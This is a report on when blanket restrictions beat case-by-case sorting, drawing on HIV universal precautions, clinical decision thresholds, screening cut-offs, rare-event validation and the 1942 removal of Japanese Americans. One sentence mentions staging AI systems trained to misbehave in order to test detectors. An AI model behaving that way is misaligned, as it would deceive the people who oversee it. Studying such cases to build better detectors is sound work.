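# Broad precautions against catastrophic risk when safe and dangerous cases cannot be told apart

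## What is a broad precaution, and why would anyone choose one?

A broad precaution is a restriction on every member of a class, including the safe ones, because some members may be dangerous. Authorities have placed such restrictions on patients' blood, on travel during epidemics, on whole fleets of aircraft and, in wartime, on people who shared an ancestry with the enemy. Some people now argue for one on AI development. The usual alternative is sorting, which uses a test, rule or judgement to restrict only the cases that look dangerous. Sorting is appealing because it leaves harmless cases alone. The argument for a broad precaution applies when sorting works badly and one missed dangerous case would do far more damage than restricting many safe ones.

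### A rule for every patient's blood

American hospitals adopted a broad precaution in the 1980s because they could not reliably tell which patients had HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. Until then, most patients under isolation precautions had a diagnosed or suspected infection, according to Garner's *Guidelines for Isolation Precautions in Hospitals* (1996). Diagnosis and suspicion were poor guides to HIV because many carriers did not know they had it. In 1985, after the first reports of hospital staff catching the virus through needlesticks and through patients' blood on their skin, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) introduced a new strategy. CDC's *Recommendations for Prevention of HIV Transmission in Health-Care Settings* (1987) set it out in full. Since "medical history and examination cannot reliably identify all patients infected with HIV", CDC reasoned, staff should treat all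 patients' blood as infectious. It called this approach universal precautions.

CDC advised staff to wear gloves when touching any patient's blood, mucous membranes or broken skin, and to change them after each patient. Staff were to wear masks and eye protection for procedures likely to throw droplets, and gowns for those likely to splash. They were to put used needles in a nearby puncture-resistant container without recapping, bending or breaking them by hand. Hospitals no longer needed a separate isolation category for patients with known or suspected blood-borne infections, and laboratories no longer needed warning labels on specimens, since every specimen was now treated as infective.

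The HIV antibody test available at the time caught at least 99% of infections that were twelve or more weeks old, and it cleared about 99% of uninfected people. But antibodies usually take six to twelve weeks to appear, so a newly infected patient could test negative. Results might also come too late in an emergency department, where staff are often exposed to blood and seldom know who is infected. And a negative HIV test does not rule out hepatitis B, which also spreads through blood. CDC also worried about what a positive result might do to the patient, and advised any hospital that tested to make sure that infected people did not lose needed care because of it. It left testing programmes to individual hospitals and doctors and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Workers Given AIDS Guidelines*, did not recommend widespread testing. The claim that nobody could tell infected patients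 apart was therefore about staff deciding at the bedside whether to wear gloves, since a laboratory could tell them apart very well given three months.

Clinicians did poorly at judging which patients had HIV. In *Unsuspected human immunodeficiency virus in critically ill emergency patients*, Baker, Kelen and colleagues (1987) tested stored blood from 203 critically ill or badly injured people with no history of HIV infection. Six carried the virus. All six were bleeding when they arrived and needed several invasive procedures. A history of injecting drugs did not distinguish them from the other patients.

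The precautions cost little per patient but a good deal in total. In *Universal precautions to prevent HIV transmission to health care workers*, Stock, Gafni and Bloch (1990) estimated that they cost a 450-bed teaching hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, about $315,000 a year. That was over $8 million for each HIV infection prevented (which implies roughly one infection prevented every 25 years), and they judged the policy not cost-effective. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, made a much more favorable estimate when it made such precautions compulsory in 1991. As the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, OSHA put the cost at $821 million a year, less than 0.2% of the affected industries' revenues. It predicted that the precautions would prevent more than 200 deaths and 9,200 infections a year, which works out to about $89,000 per infection.

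Much of the gap probably comes from what each side counted. Stock and his co-authors divided the cost by HIV infections alone. The United States had recorded only 46 cases of HIV transmission at work since 1981, so nearly all of OSHA's 9,200 infections must have been other diseases. The most likely candidate is hepatitis B. *Universal pandemic precautions* (Weber, Babcock and colleagues, 2020) gives an estimate of 17,000 hepatitis B infections among American health workers in 1983. If the rule paid for itself, it did so mostly by preventing a disease other than HIV, which had prompted it. Taking precautions only with patients who tested positive for HIV would not have brought that benefit.

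Besides costing money, routine gloving exposed staff to latex. A guideline in the Federal Register (1997) included advice on preventing latex reactions among health workers. For dentists, *Infection control's bottom line* (Govoni, 2010) puts the average cost of infection control as a whole at about $15 a visit.

The evidence that universal precautions worked is decent but incomplete. Wong, Stotka and colleagues gave 277 physicians on two hospital medical services a daily questionnaire before and after the precautions were introduced. The share of exposure incidents in which the physician was using a barrier rose from 54% to 73%, and direct contacts with blood and body fluids fell from 5.07 to 2.66 per physician per month of patient care. These figures are self-reported and count contacts, not infections. Weber and colleagues report 58 confirmed and 150 possible cases of HIV caught at work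 in the United States between 1985 and 2013, but they credit the fall in risk to the precautions together with hepatitis B vaccine, preventive drugs after exposure and safer needles. Nobody has cleanly estimated the effect of the precautions alone. CDC later listed the lack of proven efficacy among the concerns that infection-control specialists had raised about OSHA's draft rule.

### The four parts of the argument

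The case for universal precautions rests on four claims, and a defence of any other broad precaution needs the same four:

1. Some members of the class are dangerous.
2. A dangerous member that gets through can do very large harm.
3. Nobody can reliably sort the dangerous members from the safe ones at the time of decision.
4. Restricting a safe member costs comparatively little.

Each of them can fail separately, as the hospital case shows. The first depends on the setting. In a 1988 update, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989), CDC noted that some institutions had relaxed the advice on gloves for skilled staff drawing blood where infection was very rare, such as at volunteer donation centres. CDC accepted this, provided that the institutions reviewed the policy periodically. The same update narrowed the class of fluids covered by the rule, removing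 sweat, tears, urine and saliva, except in dentistry or when the fluid contained visible blood, because studies had not implicated them in transmission.

The second claim is about how bad the harm is when it happens, which is separate from how often it happens. In 1987, HIV infection was fatal for most people who had it, but it was hard to catch at work. Of 351 health workers whom CDC had followed after a needlestick or cut involving an infected patient's blood, three (0.9%) became infected. Three other studies, with about 600 exposed workers in total, had found no infections. If 4% of patients carry the virus unrecognised, a needlestick from a patient of unknown status has roughly a one in 3,000 chance of passing it on. Anyone who finds $8 million per infection absurd is reacting to that low probability, and a defender of the rule has to address it rather than just point out that AIDS is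 fatal.

Hospitals could not sort patients by risk because antibodies take time to appear, test results take time to arrive, and patients' histories did not help. The fourth claim gets less attention than it deserves, perhaps because it looks obvious in the case of gloves. A hospital could also have protected its surgeons by refusing to operate on anyone. The first three claims support that policy just as well as they support gloves, and the only thing wrong with it is the harm it would do to patients who needed surgery. "Comparatively little" means little relative to the harm avoided and the chance of avoiding it, so judging it requires counting both the safe cases treated as dangerous and the dangerous cases treated as safe.

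### Misses and false alarms

A rule for sorting safe cases from dangerous ones can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a dangerous case treated as safe, such as a patient with unrecognised HIV whose blood a nurse handles with bare hands. A false alarm is a safe case treated as dangerous, such as an uninfected patient for whom the nurse puts on gloves.

| | The case is dangerous | The case is safe |
|---|---|---|
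| **Restricted** | Correct | False alarm |
| **Let through** | Miss | Correct |

How many of each a rule produces depends on a few quantities, and a study in an American emergency department provides real values for them. In *Unrecognized Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection in Emergency Department Patients*, Kelen, Fritz and colleagues (1988) tested blood from 2,302 consecutive adults at an inner-city hospital. They found HIV in 119, of whom 27 had arrived with a known, symptomatic infection. Staff had to guess whether each of the other 2,275 patients was infected.

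The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are dangerous, before any test. Here it was 92 in 2,275, or 4.0%.

A **proxy** is an easily measured feature used as a sign of danger. Staff could not see the virus, but they could ask about risk factors for it, such as injecting drugs. They identified a risk factor in 276 patients.

**Sensitivity** is the share of dangerous cases that a test catches. Of the 276 patients with a risk factor, 13.0% were infected, which is about 36 people. The proxy therefore caught 36 of 92, a sensitivity of 39%. (The study's risk groups leave out some 280 patients, with about six infections among them. Had the proxy caught all six, it would still have missed more than half.)

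**Specificity** is the share of safe cases that a test clears. Of the 2,183 uninfected patients, 240 had a risk factor, and the proxy cleared the rest, about 89%.

Most of the infections the proxy missed, about 50, were among 1,616 patients whose risk status staff had never established. These misses may reflect a failure to ask rather than a failure of the proxy. Some evidence supports this, since none of the 102 patients who reported no risk factors was infected, but that group is small enough that the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

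These figures let us compare three policies. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Kelen and colleagues published, assuming that staff follow each policy exactly.

| Policy | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves for none of the 2,275 | 92 | 0 |
| Gloves for patients with a known risk factor | 56 | 240 |
| Gloves for everyone | 0 | 2,183 |

Going from the second policy to the third removes 56 misses and adds 1,943 false alarms, about 35 for each miss avoided. With gloves, that may well be worthwhile, but it depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

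However, Kelen, DiGiovanna and colleagues (1989), in *Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection in Emergency Department Patients*, found that staff at the Johns Hopkins Hospital followed universal precautions in only 44% of interventions, and in only 19.5% when patients were bleeding profusely and the precautions mattered most. Staff mostly said that they had no time to put the gear on or that it got in the way of their work. If these lapses were equally common with infected and uninfected patients, the broad rule covered fewer than half of the dangerous contacts, not much better than the risk-factor policy would have done if staff had always followed it. With the same lapses, the risk-factor policy would have covered about 17%, so the broad rule still does better, but by much less than the table suggests.

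### What a broad precaution is not

A targeted measure restricts only the cases that some sorting process picks out. Examples are the hospital rule before 1985 and wearing gloves only for patients with a risk factor. Doing nothing restricts no one but results in the 92 misses in the first row. An institution can also combine broad and targeted measures. The 1996 guideline that Garner wrote with CDC's advisory committee set out one tier of precautions for every patient and a second for patients with known or suspected infections that spread easily by air, droplets or touch. The first tier covered blood, and the second added precautions for tuberculosis.

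A rule can also be wider than necessary without being a broad precaution in the sense meant here. In 1970 CDC began grouping infectious diseases into seven isolation categories. As Garner describes it, some patients were isolated more than their disease required, because staff could learn seven routines more easily than dozens. Simplicity can be a good reason for an over-wide rule, but these patients' diagnoses were on their charts, so CDC was not responding to uncertainty about who was dangerous.

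People often confuse the argument for broad precautions with the precautionary principle, a family of principles in environmental and health policy. Milder versions hold that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm doesn't justify delaying action against it, while stronger versions hold that the uncertainty makes action obligatory. Both address when to act, but not how broadly. Someone who fully accepted the principle could have defended either the 1983 rule, which already covered patients whom staff only suspected of infection, or the 1987 rule, which covered everyone. The reason to prefer the 1987 rule was that suspicion was such a poor test for infection. Some of the objections that well-known critics have raised against the principle also apply to broad precautions.

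In this report, a harm is catastrophic when it falls on a whole population or society and is too large for the usual remedies, such as insurance, compensation or rebuilding, to repair. A pandemic that kills millions is one example. The most extreme catastrophe is ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. The hospital case is not a catastrophe by this standard. Infection with HIV was terrible for the one nurse, but the hospital kept running, and CDC could count infections, study them and revise its advice within a year. Universal precautions show the structure of the argument on a smaller scale of harm, and they are unusual in that researchers could measure the base rate, the errors and the costs.

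## When does restricting every case do better than sorting them?

Wearing gloves for every emergency patient, rather than only for those with a known risk factor, causes about 35 extra false alarms for each miss it avoids. It is therefore the better policy only if a miss is more than about 35 times as bad as a false alarm. The same comparison works for any class of cases, given values for six quantities.

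### The three costs

Let p be the base rate of dangerous cases, L the loss from a miss, c the loss from restricting a safe case, and t the loss from testing one case. The test has sensitivity s and specificity f. L, c and t must be in the same unit, such as money, deaths or years of life. L is an average over all misses, including those that cause no harm, so for one contact with infected blood it is far smaller than the loss from an HIV infection.

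| Policy | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|
| Permit every case | pL |
| Restrict every case | (1 − p)c |
| Sort | p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)(1 − f)c + t |

The three terms in the formula for sorting are the misses, the false alarms and the test itself. In *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, Kohn (2009) uses the same three formulas to teach doctors, with medical treatment in place of restriction.

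Restricting every case costs less than sorting when

(1 − p)fc < p(1 − s)L + t

The left side is the loss that sorting avoids by not restricting the safe cases it clears. The right side is the loss that sorting adds through missed dangerous cases and testing. A broad restriction must also have a lower expected loss than doing nothing, which is true when p is greater than c/(c + L).

### A thousand cases

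Suppose an authority faces 1,000 cases, of which 10 are dangerous. Each dangerous case left unrestricted does 10,000 units of damage, and each safe case restricted does 1. A free test catches 95% of the dangerous cases and clears 90% of the safe ones.

Permitting everything lets all ten dangerous cases through, for a loss of 100,000. Sorting lets through half a dangerous case on average, a loss of 5,000, and restricts 99 safe cases, which brings the total to 5,099. Restricting everything results in a loss of 990.

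Sorting prevents 95% of the damage and still costs five times as much as restricting everyone. Reducing its false alarms would not help much, because the misses alone cost 5,000. What it needs is higher sensitivity. The break-even sensitivity, above which sorting does better than restricting every case, is

1 − [(1 − p)fc − t] / pL

which comes to about 99.1% here. If L is a hundred times larger, it rises to about 99.99%. Demonstrating that a test is that good is hard. To show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity exceeds 99.1%, the developers would have to run it on about 335 known dangerous cases without a single miss. For 99.99% they would need about 34,000.

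If the test costs half a unit per case, the break-even sensitivity rises from 99.1% to 99.6%. If it costs more than about 0.9 units per case, even a test that caught every dangerous case would cost more than restricting every case.

Sorting fails here because even the cases that the test clears are worth restricting. About one in 1,800 of them is dangerous, so letting one through causes an average loss of 5.6, compared with a loss of 1 from restricting it. Since the test's result will not change what anyone does, there is no point in running it.

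By the same comparison, sorting becomes better than restricting every case once c, the loss from restricting a safe case, exceeds about 5.6.

| Cost of restricting one safe case | Permit all | Sort | Restrict all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 5,099 | 990 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 5,990 | 9,900 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 14,900 | 99,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 104,000 | 990,000 |

When c is 100, restricting everyone does almost as much harm as permitting everyone. When c is 1,000, even sorting does more harm through false alarms than it prevents, so permitting everyone does the least harm. With a free test, the best policy depends only on the ratio of L to c, so a hundredfold rise in c cancels a hundredfold rise in L. The case for a broad restriction therefore has to show that L is large relative to c, not just that a miss would be terrible.

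### Treating without a test

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should run the test and follow its result. Treating without testing is the medical equivalent of a broad precaution, since every patient above the upper threshold gets the treatment, whether or not they have the disease.

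With the costs and the test in the example, sorting is the best policy when between about one in 95,000 and one in 560 cases is dangerous. The example's base rate of one in 100 is well above that range, so restricting every case is better. For given values of L and c, a rarer danger favours sorting, and a sufficiently rare one favours doing nothing. This may be surprising, because people tend to associate broad precautions with very rare dangers. A broad restriction against a very rare danger is justified only if L is enormous.

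Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein, and compares the options by how many patients die. An untreated clot kills 10% of patients and a treated one kills 2%, while the treatment, a blood thinner, kills 1% of patients who never had a clot. Treatment therefore saves eight in 100 patients with clots and kills one in 100 without, so it is worth giving when the chance of a clot exceeds one in nine, or about 11%. A further examination of the veins would show for certain whether there is a clot, but Habbema assumes that it kills 0.2% of patients. If the chance of a clot is above 80%, doctors should skip the examination and treat everyone, because the examination would kill more people than the unneeded treatment would.

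The upper threshold, above which doctors treat without testing, can fall sharply when a missed case would do more harm. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a South African study in which doctors read about hypothetical patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis, and chose whether to treat, test or do neither. For hospital patients in unstable condition, their choices implied treating without a test once the probability of tuberculosis passed 23%. For stable patients, the figure was 97%. The disease and the test, a rapid genetic one called Xpert, were the same in both cases, but an unstable patient has much more to lose from a false negative.

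When asked directly, doctors tend to want far more certainty before treating than calculations suggest they need. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues collected, the calculated probability of tuberculosis above which treatment is worthwhile was mostly around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. Their estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the medical literature, so the gap seems to arise when they combine those estimates. One explanation is that they count a death they cause as worse than a death they fail to prevent. Regret may also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. Including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9% among 28 health professionals in Rwanda, but lowered it slightly, from 2.9% to 2.0%, among 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh.

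Broad restrictions burden many people, most of them harmless, so someone who thinks inflicting harm is worse than allowing it will set c higher, perhaps ten times higher. The formulas still work with that value, but they can't show whether the view behind it is correct.

### Comparing a test with "treat all"

Putting separate numbers on L and c is often hard. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a way to judge a test without doing so. The method starts from the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would accept treatment. This threshold implies how bad the patient considers a missed case relative to an unneeded intervention, and that ratio is enough to compare policies. For example, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unneeded biopsy (Vickers, Cronin and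 colleagues, 2008, *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*).

The method scores each policy by its net benefit, the number of dangerous cases it catches minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by c/L. Treating nobody scores zero. In the example, restricting everyone scores 9.90 per 1,000 cases and sorting scores 9.49. Analysts plot these scores over a range of thresholds because patients differ in how they weigh missed cases against false alarms. A test is worth using only at thresholds where it scores higher than both "treat all" and "treat none".

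Many respectable tests do no better than treating every case alike at some risk thresholds. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues analysed 740 men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, of whom 192 had cancer. A statistical model did better than giving every man a biopsy only if the risk of cancer needed to justify a biopsy was about 10% or higher. A man who considers a missed cancer more than about nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy would therefore have gained nothing from the model.

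Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a weaker, hypothetical test that catches 40% of dangerous prostate cancers and clears 90% of other men, in a group where 10% have such a cancer. By the formulas above, giving every man a biopsy does better than using the test once a miss is more than 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm. They also cite a real prostate model that did worse than giving a biopsy to every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer. A broad policy can therefore be best even when the harm from a miss is far from catastrophic, if the test is this weak or the model this badly calibrated.

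### Moving the cut-off

So far the test has had a fixed sensitivity and specificity, but many tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case counts as dangerous. Signal detection theory is the study of that choice. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate it with pressure inside the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their simplified figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased ones from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. CREATE (2022), a homeland security research centre at the University of Southern California, makes the same point about algorithms that select air passengers for extra screening or for a no-fly list. However accurate the algorithm, some dangerous and some harmless people will get the same score.

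Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous cases but restricts more safe ones, until at the bottom of the scale every case is restricted. In an illustration by Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of breast cancer catches 80% of cancers and alarms 20% of healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2% catches 95% of cancers but alarms 50% of healthy women.

The best cut-off depends on the base rate as well as on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do. The National Academies give an example in *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, in which missing a slow-growing cancer shortens life by half a year and a false alarm does a tenth as much harm. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, the best cut-off catches 80% of cases, with false alarms for 17% of healthy people. If 1% have it, the best cut-off catches only 42% of cases, with false alarms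 for 1% of healthy people. The 1,000-case example has the same 1% base rate, but a miss there is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm instead of ten times, so the best cut-off flags far more cases.

Philosophers of science have long argued that how much evidence we should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, object that this debate has mostly ignored base rates, which are needed to work out the right cut-off. Many arguments for broad precautions have the same gap, because they account for how bad it would be to miss a dangerous case but not for how common such cases are.

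Being able to move the cut-off also weakens the 1,000-case example. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that treating sensitivity and specificity as fixed makes testing look worse than it is, because a doctor worried about misses can lower the cut-off instead of abandoning the test. Suppose the test in the example produces a score, and the scores of safe and dangerous cases follow two bell curves of equal width. The best cut-off then catches about 99.9% of the dangerous cases and clears about 45% of the safe ones. The total loss from sorting is about 658, compared with 990 for restricting everyone. Sorting still restricts over half of the safe cases but spares about 450.

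That result depends on a very low score being close to proof of safety, which is true when scores follow bell curves but often isn't true of real tests. On an HIV antibody test, someone infected last week gets the same score as an uninfected person, so no cut-off can separate the two. In the example, if 1% of the dangerous cases look exactly like safe ones, no cut-off does better than restricting everyone. A test's overall accuracy therefore matters less than whether any dangerous cases get the same scores as safe ones.

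### Why evolved alarms go off so often

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) describes a version of this problem in evolution. Suppose an animal hears a noise that may be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and failing to flee from a real lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms and that this is normal. He applies the same reasoning to panic, pain, vomiting, coughing and other defences that often seem excessive.

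The 99% figure holds only for noises right at the cut-off. Louder noises are more likely to be a lion, so the share of false alarms across all flights will be lower. (Nesse's threshold is c/L rather than c/(c + L) because his animal loses c by fleeing whether or not there is a lion. With these numbers the difference is negligible.) The principle also sets a low cut-off rather than restricting every case, so an animal following it can still ignore noises that are obviously made by a mouse.

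*The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* describes Nesse's related example of an impala that hears a sound too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to definitely be a lion. The impala could investigate, but the delay might kill it. In the notation above, t is high because the impala would have to stay near a possible lion while it investigates.

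Critics have questioned whether false alarms do as little harm as the principle assumes. According to *The evolution of personality disorders*, an overactive alarm system wastes energy, interferes with other behaviour and damages the body over time, leading to early death in many species. If so, the true c is well above the calories burned in one flight. Nesse's numbers are illustrative, and without measurements of the harm false alarms do, almost any amount of anxiety could be called optimal.

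A second criticism is that the body may overreact less often than people suppose. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* points out that drugs that alter the immune response have mostly failed or done harm in sepsis and severe viral infections, apart from corticosteroids in adults with severe COVID-19. These results suggest that excessive immune responses may be uncommon, although a drug can fail for many other reasons. They are also a reason not to assume that an alarm is safe to switch off just because most alarms are false. Nesse himself warns that suppressing a patient's cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

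### What the formulas assume

The formulas need values for p and L, and for the dangers that prompt broad precautions these are often guesses. A rough range can be enough. Habbema notes that a doctor who knows only that the benefit of treating a clot is between five and 15 times the risk still knows to treat above a 16% chance of a clot and not below 6%. In the 1,000-case example with its fixed test, restricting everyone is the best option for any L above about 1,800. Someone who is confident that L is between 5,000 and a million can therefore choose restriction without narrowing the range, but if the plausible range includes 1,800, the formulas can't determine which option is best. If L can be infinite, restriction is better for any p above zero, which is a good reason to be suspicious of infinite values.

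Doubt about whether any danger exists lowers p. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the class contains the ten dangerous cases, and that otherwise all 1,000 are safe. The expected losses become 10,000 for permitting everything, about 600 for sorting and 999 for restricting everyone, so sorting now has the lowest expected loss. Not knowing L is a problem for sorting too, because the cut-off depends on it. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues point out that a predicted risk of 40% is useless to a doctor who does not know whether 40% is high enough to act on.

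The formulas also add up losses, so ten misses count as ten times as bad as one, and savings in one place can offset damage in another. Adding them up fails for a loss that ends everything, since nothing is left to offset it. It can also fail for smaller losses if the first miss does all the damage, as when one infected traveller starts an epidemic that others would have started anyway. In that case, sorting has a 40% chance of letting at least one dangerous case through, and its expected cost falls from 5,099 to about 4,100, still far above the 990 for restricting every case.

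Losses from restrictions can also compound. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* notes that the standard model gives each decision a fixed payoff, and relaxes this assumption for animals whose energy reserves run down. An animal can flee from one noise with little harm, but if it flees from all of them it may starve. Likewise, a health system or an economy might work around 99 restrictions but not 990. In the example, if restricting everyone raises the loss per safe case from 1 to more than about 5.2, while the loss from each of the 99 false alarms under sorting stays at 1, sorting produces the smaller total loss.

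The best policy also depends on which cases the class includes. Suppose the same ten dangerous cases are scattered among 100,000 cases instead of 1,000. Restricting everyone now produces a loss of 99,990, practically the same as permitting everything, while sorting produces a loss of about 15,000. With this test, restricting everyone stops being the best policy once the class grows past about 5,600 cases. A defender of a broad restriction therefore has to justify the choice of class as well as the claim that some of its members are dangerous.

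The base rate can also change over time, even if the definition of the class stays the same. *Evolutionary psychiatry* attributes some needless anxiety to alarms that evolved when life was more dangerous. A rule can likewise become too strict if the danger declines and nobody revises it.

Finally, the formulas hold only if restricting a dangerous case removes the danger. A less effective measure is justified only when the probability of harm is higher. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, and the drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, it is worth giving to patients whose risk is at least 5%. If it reduces the risk by only a tenth, the threshold is 10%.

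If a restriction works only partly, but equally well for everyone it covers, the advantage of restricting everyone shrinks in proportion. In the example, the advantage disappears when the restriction prevents less than about 18% of the harm. But a broad rule may be harder to enforce than a narrow one, and staff at Johns Hopkins often ignored the broad rule there. If an authority can perfectly control the roughly 109 cases the test picks out, but loses track of some when it has to watch all 1,000, the broad restriction has to work at least 96% of the time to do better than sorting.

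## How can one tell whether sorting is really impossible?

The quality of the test is an input to the formulas, and in practice someone has to establish it. People who favour a broad restriction often claim that nobody can tell the dangerous cases from the safe ones. The claim can be true for several reasons, and the reason affects how long a restriction is justified. It can also be false, as it was when the US Army used it to justify removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942.

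Inexact sorting is useful if it exceeds the break-even sensitivity, and it can help even if it clears only part of the class. An authority may be able to identify many safe people even if it cannot identify any dangerous ones.

### Why sorting might be unavailable

Sometimes no test exists. Before laboratories began testing blood for HIV antibodies in 1985, nobody could have identified a carrier who had no symptoms. The claim that no test exists is fairly easy to check, since one working test disproves it. But people often say this when they mean that no perfect test exists.

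Test results can also arrive too late to prevent the harm, as HIV results could in an emergency department. That delay justifies restricting everyone only until the results arrive, so a restriction that lasts much longer than the test takes needs another justification.

Dangerous cases may hide or adapt. A group planning to attack an aircraft can send its members on harmless flights, see which members security staff pick out, and use the others for the attack. The screening then catches almost nobody from that group, however well it works on everyone else. Random checks help a little, because nobody can learn in advance how to avoid them.

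Claims that a danger is hidden are hard to refute because a lack of evidence can be taken as a sign of good concealment. In February 1942 Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the Army on the West Coast, recommended removing Japanese Americans and treated the lack of sabotage so far as a sign that it was coming. Sabotage would also have supported removal, so no observation could have counted against his recommendation. A quiet period may be weak evidence of safety if saboteurs are waiting for orders, but it is evidence of danger only if quiet is more likely with saboteurs than without them.

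There may also be a test that nobody can validate, or a good test that officials cannot apply properly or are not trusted to apply.

### How many dangerous cases it takes to validate a test

Suppose a test has caught all n of the dangerous cases it has been tried on. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this record is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same formula to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. The approximation is accurate enough once n is above 30.

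| Dangerous cases tried, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 335 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The 335 in the table is for the test in the 1,000-case example, which must miss fewer than about 0.9% of dangerous cases. If the test misses one, the number of examples needed rises to about 530. If a type of danger appears once a decade, collecting 335 examples would take more than 3,000 years.

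A test that is good enough can easily fail this trial. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have only a 19% chance of catching all 335. To have a 70% chance of passing, a test would need a miss rate of about 0.1%, far better than the standard requires.

The bound also assumes that the trial cases resemble those the test will later be used on. Known dangerous cases are often the ones that were easiest to find. For example, trying an HIV test only on long-standing infections would not reveal its weakness with recent ones. Developers can stage cases, such as actors carrying fake weapons or AI systems trained to misbehave, but detecting all of them shows only that the test works on staged cases.

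Some statisticians object to relying on upper bounds at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a figure chosen to be conservative may backfire when it is used in a later decision. The objection has merit here because the expected loss from sorting depends on the average of the plausible miss rates, not the worst one. If we initially treat every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 111 clean cases bring the average below 0.9%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, 56 are enough.

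The paper recommends using all the available information about the test instead of pretending to have none, which is good advice when the test resembles others with long records. For an unprecedented danger, the information may be little more than an expert's confidence in the test. That confidence is itself in dispute, so someone who distrusts the expert will still want the 335 cases.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If a disaster requires both a missed case and a failed safeguard, multiplying their 95% upper bounds gives a higher estimate of the risk than a 95% upper bound should.

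Opponents of a restriction who argue that the class has never caused harm face the same shortage of evidence. In the example, permitting everything is better than restricting everything only if fewer than about one case in 10,000 is dangerous. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 30,000 cases without an incident.

### When officials should not decide case by case

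A test that works well in a laboratory can work badly at an airport or border post, where staff may be untrained, prejudiced or open to bribes. One response is to replace their judgement with a simple rule, even one known to be too broad.

Legal scholars discuss this as a choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers settle before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court or official settles afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write but less to apply, so they tend to be better when the same situation comes up often. People are also more likely to comply if they can easily find out beforehand what the law requires.

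A speed limit stops some drivers who could safely go faster. Frederick Schauer, a philosopher of law, explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why we might accept this. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to disturb the diners. The ban keeps out some quiet dogs, and a waiter with good judgement would do better by making exceptions. But a waiter who is free to make exceptions will also make bad ones. The ban is the better policy if those mistakes would do more harm than turning away quiet dogs.

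When missing a dangerous case would be catastrophic, very few mistakes are enough to outweigh the benefit of exempting safe ones. In the 1,000-case example, wrongly exempting one dangerous case does about ten times as much damage as exempting all 990 safe cases would prevent. An official who is right 99.9% of the time may still do more harm than good.

This argument is much weaker when a false alarm is itself a serious injury. Distrust of officials is also a reason only to fix a rule in advance, not to make it crude. In *Rules Versus Standards* and again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), Kaplow distinguishes when a rule's details are settled from how many details it has. Lawmakers can write exceptions into a rule in advance, just as the restaurant can admit guide dogs without giving its waiters any discretion over other dogs.

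A rule still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the class it covers. If that person is prejudiced, the mistake affects every member of the class, and the officials who apply the rule have no power to correct it.

### The removal of Japanese Americans

In 1942 the Army excluded more than 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and sent most of them to guarded camps. Most were American citizens. The government told the courts that some were disloyal and that it had no time to find out which.

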